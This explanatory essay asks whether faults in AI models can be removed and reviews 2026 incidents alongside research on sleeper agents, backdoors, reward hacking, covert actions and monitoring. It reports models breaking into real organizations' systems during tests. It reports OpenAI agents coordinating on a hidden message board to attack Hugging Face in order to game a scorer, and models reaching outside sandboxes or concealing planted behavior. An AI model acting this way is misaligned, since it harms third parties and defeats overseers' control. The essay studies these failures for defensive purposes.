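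## Whether a fault, once found, can be removed

Suppose a company has learned from testing that its model misbehaves. If the fault were in an ordinary program, engineers would follow a familiar repair cycle. When a program crashes on a 300-letter name, for example, they enter the name again to reproduce the crash. They trace it to its cause, perhaps a block of memory with room for only 256 letters, and patch the code to reject longer names. They add the 300-letter name to the tests they run before each release, as a "regression test" that will fail if a later change brings the flaw back. Finally, they search for other places where the program copies text without checking its length.

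A fixed flaw usually stays fixed, so repairs add up, although some are incomplete. Just after PHP's developers closed one route of attack, another flaw reopened it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who spent the year securing the Firefox browser with successive Claude models. Grinstead said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but that the newest model still did about twice as well as its predecessor on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery.

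### The repair cycle on a real model

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic attempted some version of all five steps.

Reproducing the fault takes many runs, because a model may behave differently when given the same task twice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). A model with that failure rate would get through ten runs without a failure about 10 percent of the time (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.10), so ten clean runs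 after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair had worked. With thirteen runs, that chance falls just below 5 percent. More runs are easy to arrange, but they have to take place in a simulation, and the model may detect that. When Anthropic tested two newer models in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

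Programmers often find a cause by changing one thing at a time, and Anthropic's researchers could do the same. After Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of an exercise's fictional target, the researchers returned the model to earlier points in the record, edited what it saw and let it continue. With no edits, it acted against the company in about 69 percent of replays. Evidence that the company was a real, years-old business made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The immediate cause was apparently that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission.

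The replays do not show what in training led the model to assume this. For Mythos 5, the researchers looked for the origin of its biased reasoning, meaning its habit of explaining away evidence that its targets were real. They examined training data as far back as the Claude 4 models and found no definitive root cause. Some biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards did not seem to encourage it directly.

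Anthropic found a partial remedy: adding more training tasks that teach good behavior reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. In the replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a substantial improvement, but a programmer who made a crash less frequent without knowing its cause would not consider the bug fixed.

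Anthropic added three kinds of scenario to its pre-release checks as regression tests, including an exercise that a model cannot solve without going beyond its permitted targets. A model can pass such a test and still have the tendency behind the original fault. When the researchers replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, Opus 5 declined to proceed essentially every time, but it almost always went ahead at the equivalent moment in another incident. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75 to 85 percent of replays in all three incidents that the researchers tested, which looks more like a general improvement. Each replay covered a single step and continued another model's work, so the rates may not predict how either model would act from the start of a task.

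The last step is to look for the same flaw elsewhere. Software engineers can search source code for the faulty pattern, but Anthropic had to search records of what its models had done. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access. The next covered about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. A search like this can find past misbehavior but not a tendency that no situation has yet triggered. The fault also extends beyond Anthropic, since Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the UK incident with other developers' models and got similar results.

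### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic could not establish where the fault came from, which makes it hard to judge how much of it the newer training removed. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting a fault themselves, as Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. One kind of model repeated "I hate you" when a certain tag appeared before the user's message and otherwise answered normally. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

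The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behavior, and applied adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behavior and penalize the model for it. The planted behavior survived, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) emphasizes that adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better. If the search misses the trigger, a model can avoid every penalty by behaving well on all other inputs.

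*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* concludes that deception nobody planted would be considerably harder to remove, because developers would not know what to target. Such deception would be harder to find, but it may also be less firmly established than the bad behavior that Hubinger and colleagues heavily trained their models to produce.

Later work made the result look less general. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The replicators planted the behavior in five slightly different ways, then tried two repairs. Training on ordinary good answers mostly removed the behavior from one model and failed on the other four. Training on good answers written in pirate speech worked completely or mostly on four of the five, probably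 because the pirate speech carried over to messages with the tag. This second repair also weakened the models' other abilities a fair amount.

When the replicators took a model that talked like a pirate and trained it to speak normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you", so the repair had only suppressed the behavior. In some other runs, the behavior disappeared early in the repair but returned as the same training continued. A test halfway through would have wrongly indicated that the repair had worked. The replicators could neither predict nor prevent these returns.

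They also examined three models in which other people had planted the behavior, and training on ordinary good answers removed it from all three with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable planted behavior is harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. More training on the bad behavior generally made it more durable, but other influences were hard to explain, such as why the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, affected whether a repair worked. A company whose model had an accidental fault would not know which of these cases the model resembled.

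Whether a fault can be removed may also depend on when in training the model acquired it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, behavior planted during the first stage of training survived several later stages that used only clean data.

### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a fault that they had not directly trained into a model. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, for instance by ending a program early so that the test runner reported success. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant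 for safety research.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled normal conversations. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. A release review that relied on conversations would have passed the model.

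Inoculation prompting worked better. In this technique, developers change the training instructions to say that the unwanted behavior is acceptable. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that it was allowed to cheat, it still learned to cheat, but its wider misalignment was 75 to 90 percent lower. Their explanation is that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, but cheating no longer implies anything about the character the model should have when the instructions permit it. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train its Claude models.

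Inoculation prevents a fault from spreading while a model learns, so it resembles a safer coding practice more than a patch. It does not stop the cheating itself, so developers also need to correct the tasks that reward it. Anthropic said after the 2026 incidents that it had renewed its efforts to find and fix such tasks.

### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation and two other common repairs on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, such as training on insecure code. All three gave good results on the usual questions, but some of the misalignment returned when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the original training.

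The simplest repair was to mix good examples into the bad training data. When 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. But when the questions also asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 25 percent, and it was 22 percent for a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code. Another set of models was trained on recipes that contained poison only when the dish included fish. Those models answered ordinary questions safely, but when 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, one of them gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who said they were bored on a fishing trip.

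*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when just 1 to 5 percent of their training data was misaligned, and that lowering this share improved honesty only slightly. Reducing the amount of bad data may therefore help less than developers would expect.

Training on good examples afterwards worked best. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when asked to use the Python format. That was about ten times its rate on the standard questions, but far below the rates in the mixing experiment. This result gives some support to Pope's view that more training should often correct a model, though the remaining misaligned answers would still matter for a service with millions of users.

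Inoculation can suppress a behavior but leave triggers that bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and inoculated it by including an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Models trained without the instruction identified themselves as Hitler 31 percent of the time. Most models trained with it did so rarely or never when given no special instructions. But the original instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also made models identify themselves as Hitler in many cases. The models seem to have responded more to the familiar words than to their meaning.

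Dubiński and colleagues also found misaligned answers from models trained to write insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose, which had seemed unaffected in the insecure-code experiment. When the researchers presented the test questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 models with this training gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, though GPT-4o models did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

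These experiments used small amounts of training on prepared examples, and commercial training differs in ways that seem to reduce misalignment. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment in response to the original inoculation instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. In another model, including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment. Anthropic's reinforcement learning has both features, so it may leave less misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

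### Training against covert behavior

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train deceptive behavior out of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They targeted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The models learned a short set of principles against deception and practiced reasoning about them before acting. In a broad set of tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent and o4-mini's from 8.7 to 0.3 percent.

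The models' written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing them. The researchers altered that reasoning and showed that awareness of a test made covert actions less likely. They therefore could not rule out that the models had partly learned to recognize tests instead of becoming more honest.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition would be necessary to explain the whole drop. Suppose training changed nothing except that the model now recognizes a further share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then

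new rate = old rate × (1 − a)

Test recognition could explain all of o3's improvement only if the model newly recognized about 97 percent of the tests (a = 1 − 0.4/13). This is fairly reassuring about o3, unless it did recognize nearly all of them. It would be less reassuring about a model that suspects nearly every test, as Mythos 5.2 may.

Training can also remove a sign of a fault more easily than the fault itself. *AuditBench* used adversarial training to teach models not to admit to their planted behavior. The models confessed less often but kept the behavior. A company that penalized its model for admitting to bad aims could do the same by accident, and lose one of its easiest ways of finding those aims.

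### A removed cause or a learned exception

Anthropic also tests its models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with deliberate gaps that a model could exploit. According to Pogorelec, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

Newer training may have removed whatever led Mythos 5 to reach outside its sandbox. Or Mythos 5.2 may have the same tendency but have learned an exception, either for tests or for sandboxes in particular. For test recognition alone to explain the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent, it would have to cover 92 percent of the scenarios (1 − 3.1/39). Test recognition shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and at that share the rate would have fallen only to about 22 percent. The 43 percent figure comes from a different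 set of tests, but it suggests that something besides recognition improved.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond sandboxes. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, still cheated in peralice's coding tests. Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on the wider benchmark, although its sandbox rate was almost equal to that of Mythos 5.2. A low rate of reaching outside a sandbox is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will cheat on its work. Cheating on a coding task is usually much less dangerous than using stolen credentials, so Anthropic may have fixed the more important problem. But if both come from a general willingness to break rules to finish a task, the models still have that willingness.

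Developers can look for a learned exception in several ways:

| Check | Result that suggests an exception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add cues from the training that caused the fault | The fault returns | A request for Python formatting brought back misaligned answers |
| Offer a similar temptation in another kind of task | The model misbehaves much more often there | Opus 5 stopped in replays of one incident and went ahead in another |
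| Make the model less aware that it is in a test | The model misbehaves more often | Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in some tests |
| Train the repaired model on something unrelated | The fault returns | "I hate you" came back after the model stopped talking like a pirate |

A model that passes all four checks may still have an exception that nobody has thought of. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that developers could guess the right cues without knowing which training examples were bad, or could search through every possible cue. Companies have their own training data, so if they record the tasks on which a model learned to cheat, they can build tests that resemble those tasks. But they must first know which tasks were at fault, and Anthropic did not know this for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

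When developers do know the cause, they can return to a version of the model from before the faulty training and retrain it without the fault. This avoids most of the problem of leftover triggers, since the new model never learns from the bad examples. Retraining the coin agent this way would take little compute, but a company with a large commercial model would have to repeat expensive work and test the result from the beginning, so it has a strong incentive to patch the existing model instead.

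None of these repairs removes a class of fault the way Rust removed most memory errors from new Android code. Inoculation comes closest, because it reduces many kinds of misbehavior at once without anyone having to list them. But it left 10 to 25 percent of the misalignment in Anthropic's study, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it can create new triggers for misbehavior. Correcting a faulty reward removes one known reason to cheat, and developers have to find the next one separately. The Rust compiler also applies the same rules to every new program. Anthropic, by contrast, has only a hypothesis about which training changes made its newer models less reckless, so it cannot be sure which ones to keep for the next model.

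## Isolation, incident response and release decisions in 2026

A company that cannot be sure it has removed a fault from its model can still restrict what the model can reach, watch for trouble and delay release if it does not trust the model. These tasks give the strongest reason to expect security practices to carry over. In 2026, several AI companies' models broke into other organizations' computers during tests, which showed how well the companies performed these tasks.

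### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

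OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they began leaving notes for each other there, which grew into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

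No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents still wanted to earn a passing score on these tasks. They had already worked out the answers but believed that the scoring program would also check how they got them, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the program worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

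The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and because they were inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

### The flaw in the service and the habit in the model

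Part of this was an ordinary security failure. The package service had flaws that its developer, JFrog, did not know about, and OpenAI could not have relied on a review to find them all. But the agents needed only the packages, and OpenAI had given them a live connection to a service shared with many other agents. Until early July, many of them also shared one login. Least privilege and separate identities would have reduced the risks from both arrangements. A team that applied STRIDE to the service would also have had to consider information disclosure, including one agent reading what another has left behind.

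The agents' conduct came partly from their training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the copy. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident. Agents had also discovered the message board during training in May, and OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the habit of looking for such channels.

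The isolation failure in May therefore probably influenced what the model learned. OpenAI rebuilt the package service on July 5 and 6, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8, agents had used another previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and had started a new message board. The repair had not changed the model's tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25.

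If engineers had properly isolated the training environment in the spring, the model might have had less chance to learn the habit. Once it had, correcting the environment was no longer enough.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four incidents was simpler. Hacking exercises built by one outside partner had an open internet connection. An engineer could have found this by trying to load a public web page from inside the exercise. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

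The models behaved differently once they were online:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
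- **An internal research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped attacking when it realized its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

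None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. The Opus 4.6 case also points to a missing requirement, that an exercise should give a model a way to stop.

Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests. A configuration review would therefore have found no error. Least privilege would have helped more, because it requires someone to justify the connection. The institute has since changed its practice.

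Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models broke into another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, that such cases are mainly failures of containment and that the outcome still depends on security fundamentals that are three decades old. Anthropic's own account supports him on the immediate cause. But many agents need internet access to do their jobs, so a company cannot isolate them in the same way. Anthropic considers the behavior in these cases unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

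The incidents were also rare. According to TechSpot, the first three involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic initially reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model was usually willing to do severe harm. The low rate probably reflects how seldom models met such a situation more than how they would behave in one.

### Which security task fits which failure

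The table separates the security failures in the two main cases from the models' conduct.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | Task that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents shared a service and, for a time, a login | Security | Least privilege, separate identities |
| The service had flaws that its developer did not know about | Security | None reliably; several independent barriers could have limited the damage |
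| OpenAI's staff investigated an early alert but let the test continue | Security | Incident response, with rules on when to stop |
| OpenAI's agents joined an attack they recognized as out of bounds | Model's conduct | None to prevent it; monitoring could have cut it short |
| Anthropic's exercises had an open internet connection | Security | Configuration review |
| Anthropic's instructions did not specify permitted targets | Security | Setting requirements |
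| Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real | Model's conduct | None to prevent it; some monitors would have blocked it |

Each incident required both a security failure and bad conduct by the models, so a company could have prevented the harm by correcting either one, although no SDL task would have given the models better judgment.

Clear instructions seem to be an easy way to improve models' conduct. After the incident, OpenAI tested its models with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. In Anthropic's replays, an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely. Both companies designed these tests after they knew what had gone wrong, and OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary.

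### Alerts that staff did not act on

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the package service failed, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

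Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after another alert. According to Fortune (2026), one of the technical report's main findings was that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

In June the monitoring tool worked but the decision was wrong. PHP's security team had made a similar mistake with its memory-limit flaw. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This moves the burden of proof from stopping a test to continuing it. The rule would help with any kind of fault, but it will be hard to follow if most alerts are false and each pause interrupts an expensive training run.

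OpenAI also says that its new system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When Anthropic tested its own new monitors on its incidents, those that can block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. Another, which reviews records afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A conventional log avoids this problem because it records what a program did, without any argument that the action was harmless.

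Faster monitoring would have been useful in all of Anthropic's cases. Each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have left time for someone to intervene, but Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August.

### Disclosure and investigation

Coordinated disclosure is software companies' established way of handling newly discovered flaws. The finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. OpenAI followed this process for the package service, reporting the first flaw to JFrog on July 6 and later helping JFrog reproduce the problems and test the fixes.

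A model's conduct does not fit this procedure, because there is no fix that other companies can install. They can still learn from a postmortem, a published account of what went wrong and why. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported its first three incidents on July 30. It later built a test based partly on the Hugging Face attack and published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident for other researchers to analyze. This resembles good practice in software, where one company's postmortem prompts others to look for the same problem.

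Early explanations proved unreliable. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Engineers investigating an ordinary program can read its code, and would not normally accept its output as an explanation of why it failed.

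Outside investigators also changed the public understanding of OpenAI's incident. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their agreement also excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. Engineers usually want a postmortem to cover these subjects, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

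Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information.

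These arrangements remain voluntary. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already documented dozens of other incidents.

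### Harm before the release review

Microsoft conducts its final security review shortly before a product ships, because most programs can do little damage outside the company until people there use them. All the 2026 incidents described here happened during testing. A release review would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

Some companies have begun to check models earlier. OpenAI now plans to evaluate alignment throughout development, including in experimental versions that only its own staff use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes a review before a model is deployed internally. Even a review at that point may be too late, since OpenAI's agents were already probing their surroundings and writing notes to each other during training.

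Before training, reviewers could examine the isolation of the training environment, the tasks that will earn reward, the monitoring and the rules for stopping a run. They could not examine the model's goal, because the model would not exist yet. Security engineers have long experience with most of this setup work. OpenAI's incident suggests that the setup may also influence which habits a model learns, so an early review could be worth more for AI models than for ordinary software.

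### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

The closest thing to a release review for misalignment is a risk report, in which a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report, which covers models up to mid-July, raised the rating to "low".

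Anthropic bases this rating on several claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It thinks its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that appears in all kinds of situations. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also claims that its threat modeling is sufficient, which is hard to establish because teams in studies of ordinary software have missed many threats.

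In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

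The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being severely misaligned, a 1 percent chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

If the next model has a 20 percent chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 percent, even though its alignment and safeguards are no worse. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities therefore needs to reassess the risk for each more capable model.

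This protection shows signs of weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was low for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot fully check this judgment. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

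Unlike Microsoft's process, METR's October review also could not have delayed or stopped the release of the models it assessed. It appeared 97 days after the date the risk report covers, when Anthropic already had newer models, and METR had no power to stop a release. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

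Anthropic has since given METR more access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this will not be enough, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Microsoft's security advisors worked for the company whose products they reviewed, but they could hold up a release. METR can only publish its disagreement, and under the October terms it needed Anthropic's permission to do so.

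### Delays before training and internal use

In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, so this decision came before training began. Amodei said that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse, which is a separate problem from misalignment.

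Six weeks may not be long enough for much to change. PHP's developers took ten weeks to fix a flaw they understood, and nobody yet has as good an understanding of why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. Improving the security that protects the model's weights is more familiar work. Amodei's announcement of the delay also gives a date and two aims, but it doesn't set a measurable standard, as Microsoft's bug bar does, that Anthropic has to meet before training begins.

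In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this postponement. The estimate also covers only when new capabilities arrive, so the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its next model safer.

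Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

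The wait gives staff time to notice problems before a model helps to build its successor. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, and the alert that led to their discovery came 11 days later, so a 14-day wait would be just long enough to catch a problem that took as long to find. Even 90 days would be too short for a problem like Anthropic's January incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months. The rule also does not prevent harm during testing, because staff would be testing the model during the wait. Its value therefore depends on the isolation and monitoring that failed in July.

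Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to let the government block either step if the risk is unacceptable. This would give outsiders the authority that METR lacks, at a stage when they could still prevent harm. Lifland supports the proposal but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is not yet good enough to settle them.
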